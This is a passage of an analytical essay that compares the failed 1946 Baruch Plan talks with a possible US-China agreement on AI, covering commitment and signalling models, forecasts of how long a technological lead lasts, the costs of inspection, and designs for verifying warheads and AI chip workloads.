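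A penalty also depends on somebody noticing the breach. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines shifts in power that states cause by investing in arms. If rivals can see the investment clearly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a *fait accompli*. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence, so poor visibility endangers even a follower that is keeping its word.

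A lower chance of detection also raises the penalty needed to deter a breach. In the example, the penalty must exceed 60 if the chance of detection is 50 percent. At 25 percent it must exceed 120, which is more than sole possession is worth.

Exchanging hostages creates a penalty without an outside enforcer. Each side hands over something it values and loses it if it stops carrying out the deal. In the example, each hostage would have to be worth more than 30 to the side that gives it. It should also be worth little to the side that holds it, or the holder has a new reason to break the deal. Kings used to exchange sons, whom they valued highly but who were of little use to their captors. It is harder to think of an equivalent that a modern state could offer and that would be comparable in value to a monopoly on the bomb. An AI leader could put some of its data centers on the follower's soil,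 but the follower could seize the chips and use them.

A third party could instead hold both sides' assets until each had done its part, so that neither would be exposed to the other. But the third party would have to be able to resist whichever side wanted its assets back.

The authority proposed in 1946 would have struggled to keep control of its plants, because they would have stood on the territory of countries that could seize them. An authority strong enough to prevent seizure would have a decisive capability of its own, and both sides would have to trust it. With AI, depositing model weights protects the follower only if somebody can confirm that no other copies remain in use.

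These remedies all try to change what the second mover gains by stopping. Reassurance instead helps each side find out whether the other wants to stop at all. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that a state can show good faith through a gesture that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by making. This works only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Kydd thinks they usually would be, because an untrustworthy state that cooperates also passes up a chance to exploit the other side.

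Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out a numerical version of the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two players each choose whether to cooperate, first for small stakes and then for larger ones. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, while a hostile player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other. Either type loses 1 if exploited and gets nothing if neither cooperates.

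The first round's stakes must be high enough that a hostile player won't cooperate just to win trust and then cheat when more is at stake, but low enough that a benign player will take the risk. With these payoffs, if each player thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is benign, the gesture is convincing when the first round's stakes are between 40 and about 67 percent of the second's. If each thinks the chance is only 10 percent, the range narrows to between 20 and 25 percent. A suitable gesture always exists in theory, but it is harder to find the more the players distrust each other.

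When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, medium stakes worked best, as Kydd's theory predicts. But participants cooperated much less often than the model implied, and low initial trust hurt them more than it predicted. Governments may behave differently from laboratory participants, but there is no obvious reason to expect less suspicion from people responsible for a country's survival.

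The theory also shows why some possible gestures in 1946 would have been weak. If the United States had stopped making bombs for a few months, it would have kept all those it had, so a government planning to back out halfway could have made the same gesture. Letting the new authority keep accounts of the American plants, which Lilienthal's consultants had thought might be necessary early on, would have been more convincing because Washington could not have taken back the information it revealed. Even a convincing gesture shows only what a government wants now and does not bind the next one.

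### Did either side want a deal in 1946?

This reasoning assumes that both sides prefer completed control to racing. If one of them doesn't, that preference is enough to explain why the talks failed, without a theory of commitment. The evidence for this simpler explanation is strong. Gromyko's recollections of Stalin support it, as does Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that Washington had given up hope of international control by mid-1946. The lack of an American timetable is also odd if the government expected to complete the deal.

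A government that doesn't want a deal is hard to tell, though, from one that doesn't expect the other side to keep it. In the example, a follower that values completed control at only 35 will refuse to go first however much it trusts the leader, because racing is worth 40. A follower that values control at 70 but sees a 30 percent chance that the leader will finish values going first at only 35, so it refuses too. Both probably blame the leader. Gromyko's remark that Stalin expected Truman to keep his bombs fits both explanations.

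A government that wanted international control but feared being cheated should welcome protections against betrayal, while one that never wanted control should raise new objections. By this test, neither side looks very sincere. Moscow softened its position on the order of steps in 1947 and 1948, but it continued its own bomb programme throughout. The United States had a respectable reason for rejecting the 1948 offer, but for two years it had also set no date for its own promised disarmament.

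So the commitment problem probably did not cause the failure by itself. Fearon similarly argues that fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war, but did not cause the First World War by itself. Zaidi and Dafoe add that 1946 is a single case, and that historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one. Because a single large shock could have changed the outcome, they prefer to learn from how the participants reasoned.

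On that evidence, the commitment problem was real. Bush worried about the Soviet army and Wallace worried about one-sided disclosure, but both were concerned with what could happen to a country that went first. Wallace, at least, had this concern even though he wanted a deal.

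## How long does a technological lead last, and when is an offer worth making?

A leader has little reason to hurry an offer if it expects to stay ahead for twenty years, but if it expects to lose its lead in three, it must use that lead soon or not at all. American officials held both expectations about the atomic bomb in 1945, and their willingness to approach Moscow depended roughly on which one they held.

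### How long did Washington expect its monopoly to last?

Vannevar Bush and James Conant gave the shortest estimate. On 30 September 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, they wrote to Stimson that any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years. They reasoned that other countries' physicists already knew the basic science, so the American lead was mostly in engineering, which others could repeat. A lucky discovery, they thought, might even put a latecomer ahead. Since secrecy would protect the lead so briefly, they wanted the United States to publish everything except manufacturing and military details once it had demonstrated the bomb. Countries would then exchange research through an international office, whose staff could enter laboratories and military sites everywhere. Zaidi and Dafoe count the memorandum among the earliest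 proposals for international control.

General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build an atomic bomb. He believed it had little high-grade uranium ore of its own, and during the war he had tried to buy up the world's supply for the United States and Britain. He also had a low opinion of Soviet industry and engineering. If he was right, the United States could wait for terms it liked.

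James Byrnes's forecast fell in between. In June 1945, after hearing from executives of the companies that had built the atomic plants, he concluded, by his own later account, that another country would need at least seven to ten years to build a bomb. As secretary of state that autumn, he hoped the bomb would strengthen his position with the Soviet foreign minister, and he opposed Stimson's idea of approaching Moscow directly. Forecasts and policies didn't match perfectly, though. Bush expected a short monopoly but still insisted on handing it over in stages.

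Intelligence analysts had little information from inside the Soviet project, so they based their estimates mainly on its likely uranium supply and on how long the American project had taken. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that the earliest remotely possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. It repeated both dates in July 1949.

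The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. CIA analysts repeated the same two forecast dates on 20 September, after American aircraft had collected fallout from the test. There is little sign that these forecasts changed the American position in the talks, which had stalled by 1948. But an official who expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953 had one less reason to seriously consider the Soviet offer of two simultaneous conventions.

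The monopoly lasted four years, about as long as Bush and Conant had expected, but their forecast was right partly by luck. They had not counted on Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who gave the design of the Nagasaki bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely copied it. Groves's uranium argument failed because Soviet miners found enough ore in eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. He knew better than almost anyone how hard the American project had been, and this may have led him to overestimate how hard it would be to repeat.

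If the two sides had signed a treaty in August 1946, when Groves estimated that the American stages would take five years or more, the last stage would have ended in August 1951 at the earliest, two years after the first Soviet test. Five years was well within the monopoly that Groves forecast but longer than the one Bush forecast. The American sequence could therefore work only if the early stages stopped the Soviet programme, which was a large part of why Moscow disliked them.

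### Measuring the AI lead

An AI lead is easier to measure because both sides release models that outsiders can test. The usual method is to find when the leader first released a model as good as the follower's best.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

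The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, measures AI models with a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

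On 1 May, CAISI (2026) used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model was level with an OpenAI model released about six months before it.

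The most recent figure is the smallest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with the best proprietary models available to the public, using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Figures taken on release day therefore understate the typical gap.

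The lag of open-weight models only approximates China's lag. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. A proprietary Chinese model could be ahead of Kimi, and laboratories in both countries may have better unreleased models.

The choice of tests matters even more. V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight on CAISI's suite, which included non-public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, so the private figures are probably more accurate. A three-month lead on a public index may therefore be somewhat longer in practice.

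Some abilities also matter more than others for coercing a rival. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how the release upset American estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

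Older estimates of the lead are useful mainly as history. In September 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that DeepSeek's R1 model had "temporarily" narrowed the American lead from 18 months to 6 (Clark 2025, *Questions for the Record*). He relied on Anthropic's own tests of R1, which was released that January. His answer is still a useful warning that the lead can change quickly, since by his estimate a single release removed two-thirds of it.

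### A lead in models and a lead in compute

The American lead in compute is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, and that new capacity is doubling every nine months. A sevenfold gap is nearly three doublings, so if China's capacity grew at the global rate, China would need a little over two years to reach the present American level. This estimate is rough because Chinese firms can rent chips abroad and rival firms split the American total.

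A lead of about two years in compute produces a lead of only months in models because a follower can read published research, avoid many of the leader's failed experiments, and train on the outputs of the leader's models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If the committee is right, American firms could lengthen their lead by releasing their best models later or guarding them better, and a Chinese developer that relies on copying would find it much harder to overtake them than to catch up.

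A lead in chips also keeps its value in a negotiation longer than a lead in models. An offer of today's best weights loses most of its value once the follower has trained an equally good model. Chips become outdated too, but a follower that has matched the leader's model still needs them to serve it to millions of users or to run thousands of copies. Clark made a related argument for export controls on chips, saying they preserved America's bargaining position in setting international norms. He thought America should use the controls before the arrival of the powerful systems he expected in 2026 or 2027.

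### What a shrinking lead does to the bargain

In the payoff example from the previous section, each side got 70 if control was completed, and a side that went first and was abandoned got 20. A side that values racing at *r* should therefore go first only if it thinks the chance of completion is at least (*r* − 20)/50.

The first row of the table is the original example. As the lead shrinks, racing becomes worth less to the leader and more to the follower, until it is worth the same to both in the second row. The last two rows change the assumptions further.

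| Situation | Race worth to leader | Race worth to follower | Chance of completion the leader needs to go first | Chance of completion the follower needs to go first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear lead | 60 | 40 | 80% | 40% |
| Near parity | 50 | 50 | 60% | 60% |
| Near parity, with a close race dangerous to both | 40 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Widening lead | 75 | 25 | Will not go first | 10% |

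When a clear lead gives way to parity, the leader's threshold falls by 20 points and the follower's rises by 20. Parity therefore shifts some of the burden of trust from one side to the other without reducing the total. The follower is the obvious side to go first when the leader is clearly ahead, but there is no obvious choice at parity.

Parity does let the bargain survive a larger drop in the value of completed control. With a clear lead, the leader gains only 10 from completed control and the follower gains 30, so a modest drop can make the leader prefer to race. Suppose that permanent inspection lowers the value of completed control by 15 for each side, to 55. A leader that values racing at 60 then prefers to race, while at parity both sides still prefer control. However, each side at parity would have to think completion about 86 percent likely before going first.

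Nor does parity reduce the second mover's temptation to stop halfway, which doesn't depend on what the race was worth before the deal.

These values depend on forecasts as much as on the present gap. In 1945 the United States had a monopoly, yet an official who agreed with Groves would have put a higher value on continuing alone than one who agreed with Bush. A leader can value the race less while it is still ahead if it believes its lead is disappearing.

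### Can the controls be ready in time?

The measurements above create a problem for an AI version of Baruch's formula, under which the handover waits for working controls.

Plan A is the agreement between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. This is a supporter's estimate, since the blog's author helped write Plan A and has recommended grants for organizations developing the technology. The estimate also covers only the equipment. The two governments would still have to trace existing chips, move them into monitored data centers, install the equipment and satisfy themselves that nobody had tampered with it, so one to two years is more like a minimum for how long working controls would take.

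With a lag of three to eight months, the follower would match the leader's present models before the equipment was ready. If controls had to come before the handover, the leader would have little of today's capability left to hand over.

A leader can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models goes unmatched. Chinese developers caught up with each American model within months, but American models have been ahead since at least 2023 because American firms kept releasing better ones. The end of the atomic monopoly is easier to date. It ended on the day of the Soviet test, even though the United States kept a larger arsenal.

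The lead depends on what both sides do during the one or two years engineers spend building the controls. If both keep developing, the leader may still be several months ahead when the controls are ready, and would have newer models to hand over. But the agreement would have restrained neither side in the meantime, and the new models would be more dangerous than the ones that prompted the offer. If the leader stops and the follower does not, the lead in models could be gone within a year.

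Both could instead promise to stop at once, which would preserve the lead in theory, but neither could verify the other's promise until the controls existed. The leader would worry that the follower was secretly catching up, and the follower would worry that the leader, with seven times as much compute, was pulling further away.

So an AI leader that insists that controls be working before it concedes anything should expect its offer to change while it waits. By the time the controls work, the weights it could have shared at the start will be ordinary. Its compute advantage would probably survive a delay of one or two years, and chips would then make up most of what it had left to offer.

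### Offer early or wait?

The case for an early offer is that the follower wants a deal most when it is furthest behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has said that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the leader does. He accepts that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign and the United States would have more. Astral Codex Ten applies the point to Plan A, arguing that China should welcome an enforced tie if it is losing the race. An early offer also leaves more time to build controls before the most dangerous systems exist.

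But the leader wants the deal least at that moment. In the example, it gains 10 from control when it has a clear lead and 20 at parity. Strong leverage also achieves less than it seems to, because a follower that accepts harsh terms out of weakness has good reason to reopen them once it catches up. Fearon's argument about promises that outlast the balance of power they were made under applies here to the follower. The concessions worth seeking early are ones the follower cannot take back later, such as a full account of where its chips are. Moscow resisted this kind of concession when Washington asked to survey Soviet uranium.

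*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) argues for a truce when the race is close. Its example is a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the start, might sensibly run. If both are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should, because each faces a serious chance of dying. Similarly, two countries that fear domination more than they want to dominate should be readiest for a truce when neither can tell who will win. In the table, this is the row where a close race is worth only 40 to each side. Both thresholds fall to 40 percent there, so less trust is needed overall.

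The argument is persuasive for countries that are already level, but weaker as advice to a leader that is still ahead, because waiting for parity gives up leverage and may mean reaching parity with no controls ready. The argument also assumes that each side knows it is level. In 2026, estimates of the gap ranged from two to ten months, and a government would not have known what the other side had yet to release.

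Automated AI research could upset both strategies. If AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, a leader with better models and far more chips can run more of these automated researchers, and its lead may widen. Goldstein and Salib call this a race with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last, and they accept that a country already winning such a race has reason to race harder. Some evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point. Even if the score reflects automated research, it doesn't show that the gap between the two countries is growing, and Raschka's figures from the following month suggest that the gap is fairly small.

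If the lead widens, waiting is the worse mistake for anyone who wants international control. In the bottom row of the table, the follower would go first with only a 10 percent chance of completion, but the leader values racing at 75 and no longer wants the deal. Waiting does less harm if the lead shrinks, because the leader loses leverage but both sides still prefer control at parity. An American government that wants a deal but cannot tell whether its lead is growing or shrinking would therefore do better to offer early.

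The leader could also start work on verification before deciding what to offer. Developing the monitoring equipment requires no concession from either side, and the sooner the controls are ready, the more the leader will still have to offer.

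## What does inspection cost the weaker side if it must open up first?

Inspectors who check whether a country is building forbidden weapons also learn where its factories, airfields and railways are, and how well it could defend them. If the leader still has its weapons, the follower has given it a list of targets. The follower cannot take back this information if it later leaves the agreement and sends the inspectors home.

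### What the Soviet Union had to hide

The uranium survey that Washington wanted as a first step would have been unusually revealing. Inspectors can check a declared plant by entering only that plant, but uranium could be almost anywhere, so surveyors would have needed access to the whole country. The UNAEC's majority wanted inspectors to move freely into, out of and within every member's territory. In 1947 it proposed some protections, such as warrants for certain searches, but the agency could still have visited any accessible place and surveyed land from the air. Moscow refused to have inspectors stationed permanently in the Soviet Union.

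The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes in *The Baruch Plan*, thought the Soviet government counted Western ignorance among its greatest assets. From 1946 to 1954, hardly any foreigners except diplomats and Communists could enter the country. Ulam thought the main purpose was to hide weakness, not the police state, which few people in the West still denied by 1947. The government had to rebuild its industry and demobilize a huge army, and a truer picture might have prompted "new and unwelcome thinking in the State Department and the Pentagon".

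Secrecy also hurt Moscow. It made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, which gave Bush and others in Washington more reason to keep American bombs. An honest survey might have made American officials more willing to disarm or more willing to threaten, and Stalin had no way of knowing which.

Joseph Lieberman, who wrote a history of the talks long before he became a US senator, suggested that Moscow feared that foreigners with authority inside the country would find things to attack or exploit. Wu cautions that the evidence available in 1972 could neither prove nor disprove this. But she also suspects that some Americans wanted to open up Soviet society whether or not it helped atomic control, which would make the Soviet suspicion partly correct.

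### The Open Skies offer

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange maps of every military installation and let each other's aircraft photograph them, as History.com's *President Eisenhower presents his "Open Skies" plan* (2009) describes. The offer was equal on paper and did not require either side to disarm. It was meant to reassure each country that the other was not preparing a surprise attack.

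Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected the idea at a buffet the same day. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955), an American diplomat's record, reports his objection that the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information each side's intelligence services already had. He wanted to reduce armaments first, whereas Eisenhower's plan would leave them in place and might even let them grow. Gromyko had also put disarmament before inspection in 1946.

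Eisenhower told Zhukov that during the war the marshal would surely have given many rubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would be reassuring. But a photograph that shows no bombers preparing to take off also shows where the airfield is, which is still useful if war comes later.

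Khrushchev rejected the offer even though, as Bohlen noted, he called Eisenhower sincere. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower told his advisers a week later that in another exchange Khrushchev had complained about proposals that governments make only for propaganda, then assured him that he did not mean this one. Soviet newspapers were harsher, and Time magazine later recalled that Pravda had called the plan "spying". Even if Khrushchev did trust Eisenhower, the United States would still have had the photographs after Eisenhower left office.

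The exchange was also less equal than it looked. Soviet aircraft would have photographed much that was already public in the United States, while American aircraft would have flown over a closed country. In October Washington offered to include its bases abroad, but Moscow still refused. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989 for all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, as FAS's *Open Skies* recounts. By then satellites had been photographing both sides for decades, so flights would reveal much less.

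### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this problem. One state, the follower in the atomic case, could secretly arm. The other, the leader, can monitor it and respond by attacking or building up its own forces. A deal can spare both states the expense of arming and the harm of conflict, but it has to meet two conditions.

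The first is that inspection must be good enough to deter cheating. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the follower will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect one that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the two sides' combined gain from having a deal, which is the most the leader can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the follower would be with the new weapons than if it were caught, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is a cheat's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain.

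With invented values of 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, inspectors need at least a 33 percent chance of detecting a programme that has a 10 percent chance of success. If the programme's chance of success doubles to 20 percent, they need at least an 87.5 percent chance of detecting it. A follower that could build a weapon quickly therefore has to accept much closer inspection.

The second condition limits how much the inspectors may learn. As the follower opens up, the leader's prospects in a war or an arms race improve, and beyond some point the leader would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Suppose the leader reaches that point when inspection can catch half of all cheating. In the example, any detection rate from 33 to 50 percent would then support a deal on the slower programme, but no rate would support one on the faster programme.

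Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspection reveals nothing militarily useful, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. The follower can then admit inspectors anywhere at any time, so the leader will notice a violation at once and can respond just as it would have without a deal. They conclude that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare.

This reasoning works for an agreement not to arm, but less well for a leader that has given up its weapons, because it can no longer respond as it could before. The model still suggests that the order of steps matters, because how much a follower can safely reveal depends on what the leader could do with the information. A map of Soviet factories was more dangerous to Moscow while Washington had atomic bombs than it would have been after Washington gave them up. The American plan scheduled the most revealing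 inspection for the stage when it was most dangerous to Moscow.

The model may also understate the cost of opening up first. In the model, if the follower expels the inspectors, its prospects in a war return to what they were before it let them in. In reality, the leader would still know where the mines and factories were. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm, but that doesn't remove this difficulty.

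### The evidence from Iraq and earlier arms control

Iraq is their most detailed case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

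Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect his own life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors wanted to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also needed access to the security organization that had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved these two kinds of sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime.

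An international inspectorate did not solve the problem, because Iraq had good reason to think one of its members was spying. A follower would have similar doubts about any AI inspectorate that drew its experts mainly from the leader's firms.

Coe and Vaynman go further and say that without this trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is harder to accept, because a government that wanted to overthrow Saddam might not have been satisfied with proof that he had disarmed. Debs and Monteiro doubt that inspectors could have proved Iraq was hiding nothing. Coe and Vaynman reply that permanent inspectors at every possible facility could have done so, and point to the thorough search that American-led investigators later carried out. But that search took place only after an invasion had removed the regime that inspection threatened.

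Britain between the world wars also feared exposing its weakness. The great powers limited large warships by treaty without any inspectors, because spies and newspapers could easily follow the construction of a battleship. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspection, which Britain resisted. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were so low that the shortage was tolerable only while other countries didn't know about it. Ministers worried about France as well as possible enemies, because if France saw how little Britain had, it might stop relying on Britain's promise to protect it against Germany. Germany did undergo intrusive supervision, because it had lost the war and had no choice.

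A better inspection procedure can sometimes make a deal possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. By 1987 the two sides had agreed on narrower rules. At a plant that also made permitted missiles, a sensor would check whether each missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

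This is good evidence that states weigh what inspection will reveal, but it doesn't show how often this concern is decisive. The arms races in the article account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The change in Soviet leadership is also a rival explanation for the missile treaty, because the successful round of talks began in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), emphasizes how leadership changes and other domestic upheavals can make agreements possible.

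### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

The missile sensor was a simple information barrier, the arms control term for a device that measures something secret and reveals only whether it passes an agreed test. Before a country dismantles a nuclear warhead, the same approach could let inspectors confirm that the warhead is real without learning how to build one.

In the most direct design, the two sides agree on a few properties a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The host puts the object in front of a radiation detector inside a sealed enclosure. A simple computer compares the readings with the agreed thresholds, turns on a green or red light, and erases the readings. American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000, using a real weapon component.

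Both sides have to trust the box, but the host worries that it secretly stores the readings, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to turn green every time. One remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. The copy used for the inspection never leaves the host's site.

Another method avoids recording the secret. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed firing neutrons through a warhead at detectors that the host has already loaded with some counts. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to a detector, the host secretly preloads it with 700. A genuine warhead therefore brings every detector to about 1,000, and this uniform result gives the inspector no information about the design. A fake leaves some detectors too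 high or too low.

The host might try to preload the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two identical sets. The inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the object in question and which to use on a warhead already known to be genuine, such as one from a deployed missile. Physicists tested the principle in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes. No arms control treaty has yet used either method to verify the dismantling of warheads.

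### Checking what AI chips are doing

An agreement on AI might allow a company to serve its existing models to customers but forbid it to train stronger ones. The same chips can do both, so counting them wouldn't show whether the company was complying. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general dilemma states face when they want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. An inspector who read the chips' memory could tell which work they were doing, but could also copy the model.

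Some checks don't require inspectors to read any data. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while much smaller groups of chips can serve customers separately. A meter on the cables between groups can help distinguish the two by measuring how much data passes. This is harder with modern training, which often has a model attempt many problems and then learn from the results, because most of that work looks like serving customers.

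A stronger check would apply the idea of an information barrier to computing. It would work as follows:

1. The operator keeps a record of each job, including the model weights, the inputs and the outputs. It gives the inspector only a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short number that changes if anybody alters the record and from which nobody can reconstruct it.
2. The inspector later picks some records at random.
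3. The operator loads those records into a sealed computer on its own premises. The computer confirms that they match the fingerprints, then repeats the calculations.
4. The computer reports only whether the results match and whether the job was of a permitted kind. Training changes a model's weights and serving it does not, so this can be a fairly simple test.

The inspector doesn't need to repeat much of the work. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1 percent of records false, 300 checks give a 95 percent chance. If the computer really reports only pass or fail, those checks release 300 bits of information, while the weights of a large model take up trillions of bits.

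The operator could still cheat by keeping honest records of some jobs and none of others, so the inspector also has to know how many chips there are and whether the recorded work accounts for all their time. Proving that there are no hidden chips elsewhere is a separate and harder problem. Chips can also produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the sealed computer must tolerate small differences without letting a cheat exploit them.

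Engineers had demonstrated several of the parts by late 2026. Cryptographic fingerprints are routine. Nvidia sells AI chips that encrypt the data they are working on and can certify which software is running. But in 2025 researchers with physical access to servers defeated this kind of certification using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and a government that owns the data center has the same access. Cryptographers can also prove mathematically, without revealing a model's weights, that the model computed an answer correctly. In 2024 a team at the University of Waterloo did this in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is fast enough for spot checks but far too slow to check everything a data center does.

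The complete system was still a design that no two rival governments had tried on each other's data centers. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose building limits into the chips themselves, such as a cap on the total calculation they can perform or a licence that the owner must renew. Chips that cannot run a large training job would need less inspection, but whoever issued the licences could switch off a rival's data centers. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that many such mechanisms were not ready to deploy, particularly those requiring hardware changes. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of one to two years for Plan A's monitoring equipment suggests that this was still true in 2026.

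### When the leader has more to hide

Inspection could be riskier for the leader in AI than it was for the United States in 1946. A country that stole atomic know-how would still have needed years to build the plants, whereas a thief with enough chips could use stolen model weights at once. A training method is nearly as easy to take, since an expert inspector could remember the important parts. A single theft could therefore eliminate a lead of a few months.

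American officials faced a milder version of this problem when they rejected their own "anytime, anywhere" proposal. An AI leader that demands full access to Chinese laboratories should expect China to ask for the same access to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the leader would probably have more to lose. It would lose even more from open research, so Plan A's proposal to publish all AI research is a large concession.

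The follower would lose most from opening its sites. Satellites can already find large data centers, but inspectors would also learn how many chips they contain, which chips were smuggled and which military customers the centers serve. The leader could use this information to tighten export controls or choose targets in a war. Weisiger points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that combining monitoring with security is harder for countries with relatively small nuclear forces. The same may be true of compute, because losing a few large sites would hurt China more than it would hurt the United States.

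Information barriers would help the leader more than the follower. A sealed computer can protect the weights and methods inside a data center, but the inspector still has to know where the data center is. China could move its chips to a few declared sites far from its military bases, which would give inspectors less to see along the way but would also make the chips easier to destroy. Inspecting randomly chosen zones would reveal only part of the country at a time. Neither measure would fully protect a follower that had to open up while the leader kept its advantage. A leader whose secrets were safe behind information barriers might not see why the follower was still reluctant.

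## Was Reagan's promise to share missile defence believable?

In 1946 the United States offered to give up bombs it already had, whereas forty years later President Ronald Reagan offered to share a defence against nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union before anyone had built it. He seems to have meant it. But Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told him in person that he couldn't take the offer seriously, and several of Reagan's own officials did not want to carry it out.

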